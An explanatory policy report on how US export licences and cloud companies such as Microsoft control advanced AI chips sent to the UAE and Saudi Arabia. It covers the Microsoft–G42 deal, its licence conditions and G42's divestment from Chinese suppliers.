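# Security conditions on AI chip exports to the Gulf through US cloud companies

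## How export licences and cloud companies can control AI chips abroad

The United States restricts sales of its most advanced AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run AI models. Since 2023 it has required a government licence for shipments to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Both states wanted large numbers of chips to build AI industries on cheap energy and state capital. The US government was willing to allow sales so long as neither the chips nor their computing power ended up with China. From 2024 the two sides worked out terms through a series of deals. The Gulf would get chips, American cloud companies would own or run most of them, Gulf firms would drop Chinese suppliers, and governments would back these commitments. The main Gulf buyers are G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon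 bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser, so the company has close ties to the government that vouches for it.

### The licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, extended its chip rules to the Gulf in two steps. In August 2023 Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it to seek licences for some A100 and H100 chips bound for certain customers, "including some countries in the Middle East", as quoted in Fox Business' *Biden administration restricting Nvidia’s sales of AI chips*. Nvidia did not name the countries. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), issued that October, extended controls aimed chiefly at China to most countries in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 from 17 November 2023. Country Groups are lists that set how US export rules treat a destination. D:5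 holds the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and the UAE was in D:4, a list based on concerns about missile technology. Nvidia told investors that the new requirement covered both Saudi Arabia and the UAE.

The stated policy toward the Gulf was lenient. BIS would presume approval for destinations outside D:5 and Macau, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in one of those places. In May 2026, BIS (2026) confirmed that a Chinese parent triggers the licence requirement wherever the subsidiary operates. On paper, a Gulf company with no such parent could therefore expect approval. The requirement still let the US government set terms and take as long as it wanted to do so.

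Under BIS's *Part 750*, the licensing chapter of the export regulations, the exporter applies for the licence and becomes the licensee. The exporter may be a chipmaker, a server builder or a cloud company shipping equipment to its own data centre. The application describes the goods, their purpose and who will receive and use them. BIS has nine days to ask for more information, decide, or refer the case to other departments, usually Defense, State and Energy. Each department then has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial, and BIS treats silence as no objection. If the departments disagree, the case goes to the chair of an interagency Operating Committee. A department that disagrees with the chair's decision can appeal to two higher committees in turn, and finally to the President.

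The regulations set a 90-day limit for processing a licence application, but the count pauses while the applicant and BIS negotiate changes, while US officials check the buyer's identity and reliability (a "pre-licence check"), and while the State Department seeks assurances from the buyer's government about how the goods will be used. Approvals for Gulf buyers moved slowly through most of 2025, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026).

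A licence covers only the goods, uses and parties in the application, up to a fixed quantity and value, and generally lasts four years. BIS can add conditions on who may hold the chips, who may use them and what the buyer must report. The exporter must pass these conditions on in writing and, where the licence requires it, get the buyer's written acknowledgement. BIS says a statute requires it to withhold licensing information unless it finds that release is in the national interest, with limited exceptions for congressional committees. As a result, much of what is known about the Gulf licences comes only from company statements and unnamed officials.

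A public rule from January 2026 on chip sales to China gives some idea of what BIS can require. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, exporters who want case-by-case review for chips such as Nvidia's H200 must arrange independent testing in the United States, check their customers and guard against remote use by others. It is mostly unknown whether the Gulf licences contain similar terms.

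Breaking a licence condition is itself a violation. BIS's *Part 764* provides for civil fines and for orders that cut a company off from US-controlled goods. Wilful violations carry criminal fines of up to $1 million and prison terms of up to 20 years. Anyone who made a statement to get the licence must tell BIS when a material fact changes. BIS can also revoke a licence without notice and order back a shipment that is still in transit.

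These powers weaken once the chips have arrived. BIS cannot switch off chips installed in Abu Dhabi by revoking a licence. It can refuse the next shipment, and it can make repairs and support hard to get, because it forbids anyone to service goods knowing that a violation has occurred. Licence conditions also stop binding exporters and buyers once the same goods no longer need a licence, though they still answer for earlier violations. This became a practical concern in July 2026, when BIS replaced most UAE licensing with a list of approved companies.

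### Smuggled chips, rented chips, stolen models

"Keeping chips from China" covers three different risks. Take an invented data centre outside Abu Dhabi with 10,000 licensed H100s.

Diversion means moving a chip, after a lawful export, to a place or user that the rules forbid. For example, a manager might send 400 chips through a free port to a buyer in China. To prevent or detect this, someone has to record serial numbers, guard the loading bay and come back later to count the chips in person. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* notes that BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities on diversion.

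Now suppose that every chip stays in its rack, but a company registered in Singapore rents 3,000 of them for two months to train a model for its parent in Shenzhen. An inspector who counts the chips will still find all 10,000. Catching this requires checking who the customer is and who owns it, which the industry calls know-your-customer checks. The risk also exists outside the Gulf. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used A100 and H100 chips through Amazon's cloud, and that the case came out only because Reuters journalists went through Chinese procurement documents.

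For years the export rules handled remote access poorly. According to Just Security, the limits on Chinese customers in the UAE came from conditions in individual licences. There was no general rule until November 2026, when BIS issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It requires a licence for chips going to overseas data centres that supply "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in D:5 countries or Macau. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. At Nvidia's published speed for the H100, that is about 760 chips. The Singapore company's 3,000 would be well above the threshold. A tenant with 500 would be below it, if the data centre and any linked to it had no other such customers. The rule also applies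 when a data centre changes its use after delivery, but exporters are in violation only if they know about the prohibited use.

Finally, suppose an American AI company uses part of the building to run its newest model for customers in the region. A technician copies the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and passes them on. Whoever gets the file can run the model on their own hardware. Chip counts and ownership checks would not help, because no chip has moved and no barred customer has rented anything. Encryption, tight limits on staff access and close monitoring of data leaving the building might help. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a research paper on cloud companies as go-betweens in AI regulation, rates good industry practice as adequate against most opportunistic attackers but "almost certainly inadequate" against state-backed hackers. Export law adds little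 protection. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS created a separate control on model weights in January 2025, never enforced it, and removed it in the November 2026 rule.

### Who owns, who operates, who rents

Control of a Gulf data centre is divided among four roles. The building's owner controls its doors, guards and power. The owner of the chips can sell or move them. The cloud operator assigns chips to users, sends the bills and keeps the logs, and the customer decides what to compute. Announcements often describe a site as "American-run" or "Emirati-owned", but these labels are not much use without knowing which role the company has.

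One company can do all four jobs or just one. In the invented data centre, an Emirati developer might own the building while an American hyperscaler (a company that runs cloud data centres at very large scale, such as Microsoft or Amazon) owns the chips and rents them out. Microsoft is the leading US example. It invested in G42 in 2024 and accepted licence conditions on its chips in the UAE. A Gulf company might instead buy the chips and either hire an American firm to run them or run them itself.

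The split matters because the risks fall on different parties. Smuggling is mainly a problem for the owners of the building and the chips. Only the operator is well placed to notice a Chinese customer hiding its identity. The operator and the customer must both work to protect a model, and a careless building owner can undo that work by letting unauthorised people near the machines. When the operator and the customer are the same company, no separate operator checks the customer. This is a central difficulty for chips sold directly to G42 or Humain. *Governing Through the Cloud* addresses it by proposing that firms using their own computing face the same duties as firms renting it out.

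### What an operator can see and do

The case for working through cloud companies draws on banking regulation. To combat money laundering, governments require banks to identify customers, keep records and block suspicious payments. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes a similar role for cloud companies, which would secure models, keep records, verify what customers do and enforce the rules. Far fewer companies can host the largest AI projects than can provide bank accounts, which makes supervision easier. Cloud companies also keep control after the chips are delivered, because they provide computing time hour by hour and can stop, while an exporter hands over a chip only once.

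The table summarizes how well the operator can see each kind of information. It is based on the paper's review of privacy policies and interviews with six commercial providers.

| Information | Does the operator have it? | Can a customer fake or hide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Names, addresses, payment details, login locations | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly, if at all |
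| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| How hard each chip is working | Some operators do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| The customer's code and data | Normally no, by design | Not applicable |

The operator knows almost exactly how much computing a customer used, but is much less sure who the customer is. This is a problem in the Gulf, because a Chinese company renting through a front would lie about its identity and pay its bills in full. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests copying the deeper checks that banks run on risky clients, including commissioned intelligence reports on whoever ultimately owns the customer. These checks seem practical for a few dozen very large tenants, but they cost money and may drive away business, so an operator has little reason to do them thoroughly unless someone insists.

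Operators can also infer something about the work being done. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips busy at a steady rate, with heavy data traffic between them and little to the outside. Researchers trained software on records from more than 3,000 jobs at an MIT computing centre, and it told different types of AI model apart with 95 per cent accuracy. *Governing Through the Cloud* cautions that the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, under tidier conditions than a commercial cloud would offer, and that even a 5 per cent error rate could mean reporting innocent customers to a regulator.

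An operator can probably tell that a customer is training a large model, but not normally whether the model is for drug discovery or missile design. Techniques that let customers prove facts about their work without revealing the work itself might narrow this gap, though they needed further development when the paper appeared. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) argues that forcing cloud companies to decrypt customer data would raise serious constitutional problems in the United States.

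A cloud operator can restrict a customer more easily than it can see what the customer is doing. It can refuse the customer, reduce the number of chips it may use or suspend its account, and *Governing Through the Cloud* calls such account-level measures "highly feasible". Blocking one model without affecting the rest of the account is harder, because the operator would have to look at the customer's code.

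All of this assumes that the operator answers to the regulator. The paper's legal discussion centres on the United States and largely leaves the law of other countries for later work. In the Gulf, the argument therefore depends largely on the operator's nationality. American courts can reach Microsoft's headquarters, executives and most of its assets. A Gulf operator has less to lose in the United States, and its strongest reason to cooperate is that it wants more chips.

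### Three tests of leverage

The US government can see a cloud company's records of how the chips are used only if a licence requires reports, officials inspect, investigators make a legal demand or the company volunteers them. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes that providers keep most records private and release them only under existing legal powers. In the invented data centre, a fair test is whether BIS would learn about the Singapore tenant without a journalist reporting it first.

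The US government's power to block future chip shipments does not by itself let it stop a training run already under way. An American operator can close the customer's account at once, and the threat of penalties gives it good reason to do so when the government asks. If a Gulf company owns and operates the chips, the government can revoke licences and cut off servicing, but the training run may well finish before these measures stop it.

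One test is whether a control can change the buyer's conduct beyond the data centre, including which companies a Gulf firm buys from, invests in and shares technology with. A cloud operator has almost no influence over those choices. The pressure comes from the supply of chips, and it is greatest when the buyer is waiting for one delivery and expects to want another. This test is the hardest to apply, because a company that drops a Chinese supplier may also have had commercial reasons, and outsiders usually learn of the decision from a press release.

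## Microsoft's investment in G42 and the conditions on its chips

In April 2024 Microsoft agreed to pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and vice chair, joined G42's board, and G42 committed to moving its data platform and other essential systems onto Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft did not disclose the size of the stake, as Mobile World Live noted, so outsiders cannot tell how much voting power it carries. The other shareholders included the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, the UAE's ruling family and the US private equity firm Silver Lake (Alper and Bing, 2024, *US lawmakers raise worries about China in Microsoft deal with Emirati AI*).

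Besides the money, G42 got access to computing power. The New York Times' *Microsoft makes high-stakes play in tech cold war with Emirates AI deal* reports that G42 could use chips in Microsoft's UAE data centre and could sell its own customers Microsoft services that run on such chips. G42 did not get chips of its own, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department issues the export licences, told the newspaper that the agreement did not authorise the transfer of AI models or AI chips.

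The New York Times traces the US government's desire for a deal of this kind to White House meetings in 2023, where officials asked technology executives how to build closer ties with foreign firms that also interested China. Raimondo travelled to the UAE twice to discuss security. *G42 Made Secret Pact to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* (Bloomberg Law, 2024) cites unnamed people who said that, before the Microsoft deal, G42 had reached an understanding with BIS to reduce its presence in China or face possible punishment. The Microsoft agreement included a commitment to remove Huawei equipment. Fortune (2024) reported that Tarun Chhabra, a White House adviser, called the deal a "positive development" for this reason.

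It was less clear who in Washington was responsible for the terms. *Commerce-backed deal with Emirati AI giant sets off alarm bells in Congress* (2024) quotes a Republican congressional staffer who had heard the Commerce Department call the deal a "totally commercial transaction" and Microsoft call it Raimondo's "brainchild". A senior administration official said the White House encouraged US firms to look for business in the UAE but "does not vet the contractual terms of particular transactions". The government evidently discussed the security terms in detail with the companies but took no formal responsibility for them.

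### The Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement

Those security terms are in the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, a contract between Microsoft and G42. The companies drafted it in consultation with the US and UAE governments, but no government signed it, despite its name. The two governments signed no separate accord, according to The New York Times, although Raimondo said she had been "extensively briefed" and was comfortable with the terms.

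Reuters' *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* explains that the contract requires each company to give security assurances to its own government. This is peculiar on the Emirati side, because Sheikh Tahnoon leads G42 and also holds a senior security post in the government that receives its assurances. A photograph in The Circuit's *China hawks in Congress debate Microsoft-G42 deal* (2024) shows him at the signing with Smith and G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao.

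Neither company has published the text, so what outsiders know comes from company statements and press interviews. In a November 2025 account of its UAE business, Microsoft listed the subjects:

- cybersecurity and physical security
- export controls and technology transfer
- data protection and responsible AI
- know-your-customer checks

It said that both companies must "meet or exceed U.S. standards" in these areas, but did not say which standards. The New York Times reported that G42 must seek permission before sharing its technologies with other governments or militaries, but did not say whose permission. The newspaper also reported that G42 may not use the technology for surveillance and that Microsoft may audit its use. Microsoft executives told Reuters that G42 would also check who its customers were, keep Chinese firms from using Microsoft's technology to train AI models, and comply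 with US regulations as they changed.

The promise to follow future US rules is potentially the most valuable of these. A new US rule might not bind an Emirati company directly, but G42's contract with Microsoft would require it to comply. The surveillance ban seems much harder to enforce. The New York Times describes surveillance as one of G42's fields, and a cloud operator normally cannot see a customer's code or data. Microsoft would have to rely on its right to audit, and nobody outside the deal knows whether that right covers G42's work for Emirati security agencies.

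Microsoft is also responsible for enforcing the conditions. It told Reuters that it could impose financial penalties on G42 and pursue them through arbitration in London. Arbitration there would let Microsoft avoid suing a well-connected company in the UAE's own courts. If Microsoft won, it could pursue G42's assets in many countries. But it would first have to discover a breach and decide that a dispute with its partner was worthwhile.

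Public accounts don't suggest that the US government could start such a case itself. It could refuse or revoke licences, but those powers come from export law. Smith told Reuters that the provisions for Raimondo's approval of later steps were "informal", adding that with her "one knows pretty clearly whether she approves or rejects something". But Raimondo left office in January 2025, and her informal understanding leaves her successor with little to enforce.

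### The second phase

Smith also told Reuters in May 2024 that Microsoft could export model weights in a second phase of the deal, which had no firm timetable. This would have been a much larger step than renting out computing time, because whoever holds the weights can run the model without Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft executives said the technology might also go to places outside the UAE, such as Turkey and Egypt.

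Microsoft needed a licence to send advanced chips to the UAE, but no US regulation at the time restricted the export of AI models. If Microsoft had sent model weights to G42, the contract and any conditions on the accompanying chips would have provided most of the legal protection.

Smith acknowledged that a company can encrypt model weights in storage, but that chips have to process them unencrypted. He thought promising ways around this were at least a year off. Microsoft was considering a "vault within a vault", a physically separate part of a data centre where it would keep the chips and weights and restrict who could enter. This would make it harder for a technician to walk out with a copy of the weights, but it would offer less protection against a trusted employee who became disloyal or hackers who broke in over the network.

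In April 2024 Smith told The New York Times that the United States naturally wanted its most important technology "guarded by a trusted US company". Microsoft is easier for the US government to hold to account than G42, but it had a poor record against Chinese state hackers, the people most likely to want the weights. In 2023 a group linked to China broke into its email service, compromising 22 organisations and more than 500 people. Smith accepted the company's responsibility for the intrusion in testimony to Congress in June 2024, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Microsoft President Testifies on Past Security Failures, Accountability Measures* (2024).

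Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected to the process as well as the risk. In May he told Reuters that Congress "still has not received a comprehensive briefing from the executive branch". Microsoft had briefed his committee twice in the previous month and the Commerce Department had briefed it once, according to the staffer quoted in *Commerce-backed deal with Emirati AI giant sets off alarm bells in Congress*. Another person, familiar with the discussions in Congress, wanted to hear from "an actual U.S. government employee" rather than someone with a "fiduciary interest" in the deal. McCaul said he would use the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 statute behind the export rules, to review every licence connected with the deal.

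Members of Congress were divided over the deal. Representative Ritchie Torres, a Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, had "complete confidence" in the administration's checks. Senator Mark Warner, the Democratic chairman of the Intelligence Committee, supported such deals in principle but wanted this one to protect American intellectual property.

In July 2024 McCaul and John Moolenaar, who chaired the China committee, wrote to the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, about their concerns (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2024). They acknowledged that Microsoft would restrict transfers of sensitive technology during the first phase, but called for "significantly more robust national security guard rails" in the second. They asked for an intelligence assessment of G42's ties to the Chinese state before any technology, services or research went to the company, and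 for a briefing on the safeguards before officials approved phase two. Alper and Bing reported that, according to an aide to the China committee, lawmakers expected phase two to include model weights and chips for training models, based on conversations with Microsoft.

Microsoft replied that it was working closely with the government and that national security would remain "a principal priority". Its executives had given a fuller answer in May, when they described customer checks, a ban on Chinese firms training models, physical separation and penalties. Microsoft later said that it had consulted members of Congress and staff from both parties while drafting the contract and had changed the text in response. That is consistent with McCaul's complaint that he had heard too little from the executive branch, and it means that Congress got much of its information from Microsoft, which stood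 to profit.

In its November 2025 account, Microsoft does not mention a second phase. It says it uses its chips in the UAE to provide access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. If those models run on the chips in the UAE, as the wording implies, copies of their valuable weights are already in the country. They would be in Microsoft's custody rather than G42's, but Microsoft would still face the theft problem that Smith described in 2024.

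### The licence approved in September 2024

Raimondo had said in April that the deal authorised no chip transfers. About five months later the US government approved some, to Microsoft rather than G42. Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal* reported the licence, citing unnamed sources. Officials had delayed it over fears that the technology would reach China. Microsoft and the Commerce Department declined to comment. The sources could not confirm the chips' maker or type, and the report gives no quantity.

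The chips were to go to a facility in the UAE that Microsoft operates. Microsoft's role affects all three of the risks described earlier, especially remote access, which the operator controls. It also lets an American company keep track of the hardware. BIS could confirm from contracts and a visit that Microsoft ran the site, but it would depend on Microsoft's records for everything that happened between visits.

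Microsoft also had to bar certain people from the building. Two sources said that the ban covered personnel from D:5 countries, which are under US arms embargo, and anyone on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties that face special export restrictions. A third source added people under Treasury sanctions. An entry ban helps against chip diversion and the theft of model weights, since someone who cannot get inside will find it hard to remove a chip or plug a device into a server. Microsoft would have to check staff, contractors and visitors with the help of the building's security guards. The restrictions also cover anyone working for an organisation headquartered in China, so checking passports would not be enough. An engineer with a third country's passport could work for a Chinese company.

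Axios also reports that the restrictions cover people physically in China. Someone in China cannot walk into a facility in the UAE, so this restriction makes sense only if "access" includes logging in over a network, which the sources do not confirm. In that case, Microsoft would have to check connections as well as visitors.

The licence also prohibited using the facility and its chips to train models for people from D:5 countries. This condition is aimed at remote access and is the hardest to check. If the invented Singapore company were a tenant, Microsoft could probably tell that it was training a large model, but to find a breach, Microsoft would also have to discover the parent company in Shenzhen.

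G42's right to resell Microsoft's services makes this more difficult. If the Singapore company bought its computing from G42, G42 would deal with it directly and make the first check, which Microsoft could audit afterwards. The New York Times gave this route as an example of how a leak might happen, with G42 selling Microsoft's AI services to companies that China had set up in the region.

As Axios reported it, the ban covers training a model but not running a finished one. A Chinese customer could in principle use the chips to run an existing model for surveillance or military planning without breaking the training ban, although the access rules might still exclude that customer. Axios also mentions no requirement to send BIS regular records or allow independent inspections. The licence may contain both, since the sources described only some of its terms. If it contains neither, BIS would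 learn of the Singapore tenant only if Microsoft volunteered the information or officials already had a reason to ask.

### The 2025 licences and the number of chips

In September 2025 Microsoft received more licences, the first that the Trump administration had granted to any company for AI chips in the UAE. It announced them that November. In Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025), Smith said that Microsoft had been close to running out of computing capacity in the country: "Thank goodness our license applications were approved when they were." His relief is decent evidence that the US government had leverage over Microsoft, because a company that has built data centres and signed up customers badly needs the next shipment.

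Less is known about these conditions than about the 2024 ones. Microsoft says only that the approvals were based on "updated and stringent technology safeguards". It does not say whether the entry and training bans carried over, or what the update changed.

Microsoft was more open about quantity. Under the Biden administration's licences, it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in a mix of A100, H100 and H200 chips. The new licences allowed it to ship the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s as GB300s, a much newer Nvidia chip. These figures measure computing power rather than the number of chips. The Associated Press' *Microsoft to send Nvidia's top AI chips to the UAE* (2025) reported that Microsoft could ship "more than 60,000 Nvidia chips", but the number of GB300s must be far lower.

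The figures are easier to picture in H100s. The export rules score a chip by its total processing performance, which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's published speed for the A100 is 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of 4,992. The H100 version for large servers runs at about 989 trillion, for a score of about 15,800. One H100 therefore equals roughly 3.2 A100s. The table assumes that Microsoft calculated its equivalents this way, but the company has not confirmed it.

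| Microsoft's chips in the UAE | A100-equivalents | Total processing performance | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already there under Biden-era licences | 21,500 | 107 million | about 6,800 |
| Further shipments licensed in September 2025 | 60,400 | 302 million | about 19,000 |
| Total | 81,900 | 409 million | about 25,800 |

By Microsoft's figures, the licences would nearly quadruple its computing power in the UAE, from 21,500 to 81,900. Semafor wrote that they would nearly triple it.

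The total is about two and a half times that of the hypothetical data centre with 10,000 H100s. The threshold in BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access, 12 million units, is about 3 per cent of this capacity. A Chinese-owned customer could reach that level and still be a fairly small part of Microsoft's business in the country, so Microsoft has to watch its tenants closely.

The approval also seemed to conflict with what the president had just said. In an interview broadcast the day before Microsoft's announcement, Donald Trump said of the most advanced chips that "we will not let anybody have them other than the United States", the Associated Press reported. He may have regarded chips owned and run by an American company as still in American hands, but he did not say so.

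### Investor, operator and auditor

Microsoft held the licences and operated the site. It also owned part of G42, had a seat on its board, sold it cloud services and had the right to audit it. This created a potential conflict of interest, because an audit that found violations could hurt Microsoft's own investment and sales.

There is a reasonable case for the arrangement. Directors normally see plans for investments, suppliers and partnerships that a cloud provider would not, and the US government hoped to influence those decisions. The House China Select Committee's *Summary of Select Committee Inquiry into Microsoft/G42 Partnership* (2024) counted the ownership stake among the steps Microsoft had taken to address concerns about China, though it warned that "the devil is in the details". Microsoft also has a lot to lose, since it could face penalties in the US and be denied the future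 approvals it needs to keep growing in the Gulf.

The board seat is probably a weaker safeguard than it looks. Smith holds one seat on a board that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs, and Microsoft has only a minority stake. Directors also usually owe their company a duty of confidence, so Smith might not be free to tell BIS about a troubling investment unless the contract allows him to.

Penalising G42 might also cost Microsoft far more in lost business than it would collect in London. G42 is a valuable customer as well as an investment, and Microsoft was likely to get much of its $1.5 billion back as G42 paid for Azure, according to Axios' *U.S., Microsoft elbow China's AI in Gulf* (2024). Microsoft plans to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and 2029, including the G42 stake. More than $4.6 billion had gone or was due to go into data centres by the end of 2025, and Microsoft cannot easily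 move those buildings if relations sour. It is also a partner of the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX in a data-centre fund that could reach $100 billion, according to CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*.

In the Semafor interview, Smith said that "the day should come when G42 gets its own license applications approved", and suggested that officials would be reassured as they learned more about the steps G42 had taken. He was speaking as a G42 director and as president of Microsoft, which audits G42 and owns shares in it, so an official who wanted a disinterested view of G42's compliance would have needed another source. Smith may well have been right about the steps, and G42 did later get a licence, according to AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*.

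Microsoft's conflict of interest matters more when the suspect is G42 than when it is a Chinese front company renting chips. Microsoft has good reason to shut out a front company, because the rent is small next to the possible penalties. Acting against G42 would mean accusing a partner, damaging its own investment and perhaps admitting a breach of its own licence. Microsoft's combined roles probably give it better information about G42 than any other American company has, but less reason to pass that information on.

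Microsoft says it has built a "strong compliance infrastructure" around the contract, based on industry practice and auditing standards. It does not say who carries out the audits or whether BIS sees the results, and it mentions no findings or penalties in its November 2025 account. An outside auditor that reported directly to BIS would largely solve this problem.

The question became more pressing in July 2026, when BIS introduced its list of approved companies. The list includes G42 and US companies such as Amazon and Apple (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). For these companies, licence conditions such as the entry and training bans lapse unless the new rule replaces them. The 2024 contract is separate and could still bind G42, but Microsoft would have to enforce it.

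## The demand that Gulf firms drop Chinese suppliers and investments

Before Microsoft invested, US officials wanted G42 to cut back its extensive business with China. In November 2023 The Wire China, a magazine that covers Chinese business, used corporate records and press releases to identify two G42 subsidiaries in China. Both were run by a former executive of Yitu, a Chinese AI company that the US government had sanctioned in 2019 over the surveillance of Uyghurs. Earlier in 2023 G42's investment arm, 42XFund, had bought a $100 million stake in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. G42 had also announced a joint Covid laboratory with the Chinese genetics company BGI and made vaccines with the drugmaker Sinopharm. Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, had dealt with Huawei before G42 existed. In 2017 Pegasus, an Emirati firm he had headed since 2015, agreed to develop smart-city and public-safety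 technology with Huawei.

Much of this was ordinary business, but American officials feared that G42 would pass US technology on. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, spoke to Sheikh Tahnoon about G42's work with Huawei and other Chinese companies, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *US intelligence probes G42, Abu Dhabi's AI powerhouse and OpenAI partner*. The officials did not release the intelligence they relied on.

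The CIA also sent a veteran officer to Abu Dhabi in 2023, under diplomatic cover, to judge whether G42 could be trusted, according to a July 2026 Wall Street Journal report recounted in The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation*. Emirati officials gradually came to learn through him what Washington wanted changed, and the operation reportedly helped ease suspicions of G42. *无孔不入的间谍！美国媒体这篇报道，应引起警觉* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, took the same report to mean that the CIA had found nothing beyond normal business and that "national security" was a pretext for unfair competition.

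The most detailed public charges came from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2024), or China committee. On 3 January 2024 its chairman, Mike Gallagher, asked Raimondo to consider putting G42 and 13 subsidiaries and affiliates on the Entity List. His letter makes four main allegations:

- Xiao was linked to a network of companies that supported China's military and its human rights abuses. The letter cites documents the committee had reviewed, which it did not attach, and The Wire China's finding that Xiao was executive director of a Pegasus subsidiary in Beijing.
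- G42 had active relationships with Huawei and with BGI, some of whose units were already on the Entity List. Here the evidence was press reports.
- An Abu Dhabi AI university that Xiao helped to lead worked with Chinese universities that the US government treats as military users. The letter quotes an article in Chinese state media by the university's chairman, who hoped it would show the two countries working together.
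- A scientist who had done Pentagon-funded research in Los Angeles, and later set up a state-backed laboratory in Beijing, had joint projects with a G42 subsidiary. Gallagher cited a magazine investigation and a Georgetown University study.

The evidence is uneven. Company records are good proof that a subsidiary exists, but they do not show that it moved any technology. Some of the other evidence is guilt by association, such as two scientists having lectured at the same conferences. The committee's web summary, *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), says the scientist "stole" military-funded research, which the letter itself does not allege.

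G42 had first replied to the newspaper reports in November, when Xiao said that safeguards protected the company's data, according to The Circuit's *G42 CEO hits back at allegations* (2023). It answered the committee on 11 January. G42's *Statement on the New York Times article* "categorically" denied the allegations of connections to the Chinese government and its military industry. It acknowledged partnerships with some Chinese companies, but said the company's strategy since 2022 had been not to engage with them in advanced technology. The ByteDance stake, which 42XFund bought in 2023, is hard to reconcile with that strategy unless G42 did not count investments as engagement.

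By then G42 was already promising to "divest" from China, a word that covered scrapping Chinese equipment, selling shares in Chinese companies, and closing offices or ending research ties.

### Removing the hardware

In December 2023 Xiao, G42's chief executive, told the Financial Times that the company would replace its Chinese hardware suppliers with American ones. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying, "We cannot work with both sides." According to CSIS, he also said that G42 could not do much more with its Chinese partners if it wanted to develop ties with American ones. BIS's licence requirement for the UAE had taken effect about three weeks earlier. Xiao's stated reasons support the view that access to American technology changed what G42 bought.

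A G42 representative later told the CSIS researchers, who visited the UAE in late 2024, that the company had scrapped $1.7 billion to $2 billion of Chinese hardware, including Huawei equipment. Another representative admitted that a sizable portion had already lost much of its value, so the real cost was probably well below that range. Microsoft officials told the researchers that Microsoft staff had visited G42's facilities and watched people remove and discard Huawei equipment.

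Microsoft's account is the best available confirmation that G42 removed Huawei equipment. It comes from employees who were there, but Microsoft owned part of G42 and needed export licences for its own UAE data centres. Neither government has published an inventory or an inspection report, so outsiders can be fairly confident that G42 removed a lot of the equipment but cannot tell whether it removed all of it.

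The US government had security as well as commercial objections to Huawei. *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* (Lim, 2024) reports that US officials allege Huawei has ties to China's military and that its devices expose customers to Chinese espionage. Huawei denies this. Removing its equipment from a data centre would close one route for stealing model weights or customers' data if the officials are right, but it would not affect who rents the chips.

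CSIS found it odd that China did not object publicly, since Beijing had retaliated when other countries removed Chinese equipment. CSIS suggested that the two governments might have reached a quiet understanding. Perhaps Beijing saw little to gain from a dispute over ageing hardware while the rest of its business in the UAE continued.

### Selling the shares

A senior G42 representative told CSIS that in November 2023 the company had "willingly" disposed of its stakes in the Chinese companies ByteDance, xFusion (a server maker) and Honor (a phone maker). In February 2024, 42XFund told the Financial Times that it had divested all its investments in China. Gallagher said on 10 February that he was glad to see G42 reduce its exposure, according to Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024). Two days later, Xiao said in an interview for Bloomberg's *Abu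 Dhabi AI Firm G42 to Pare Back China Presence* (2024) that all of G42's earlier China investments "are already divested".

None of these statements named a buyer. In July Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi Investment Firm Lunate Takes On AI Firm G42's China Fund* (2024) reported, citing unnamed people, that Lunate, a new Abu Dhabi investment firm, had taken over management of 42XFund. The fund still had stakes in units of ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com. Lunate was a unit of International Holding Company (IHC), a listed conglomerate that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs. His private investment firm, Royal Group, owned most of IHC and was also G42's parent.

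G42 referred Bloomberg's questions to the fund, which did not respond. Lunate declined to comment, and the UAE government did not reply. Bloomberg did not report when the transfer took place, or whether Lunate bought the assets or only managed them. G42's ownership was also unclear. IHC had recently said in a filing that it had acquired a controlling stake in the company, but a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the deal never went through.

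The report is also hard to reconcile with 42XFund's February statement that it had sold everything in China, which would have left no Chinese stakes for Lunate to manage. G42 might have meant that it had given up the fund, which still held the shares, but that would not explain the fund's own statement. On 11 July, five months after Xiao had said G42 had no investments left in China, the House China Select Committee wrote that Microsoft had pledged to wind down G42's investments there. The pledge may have been older than the committee's note.

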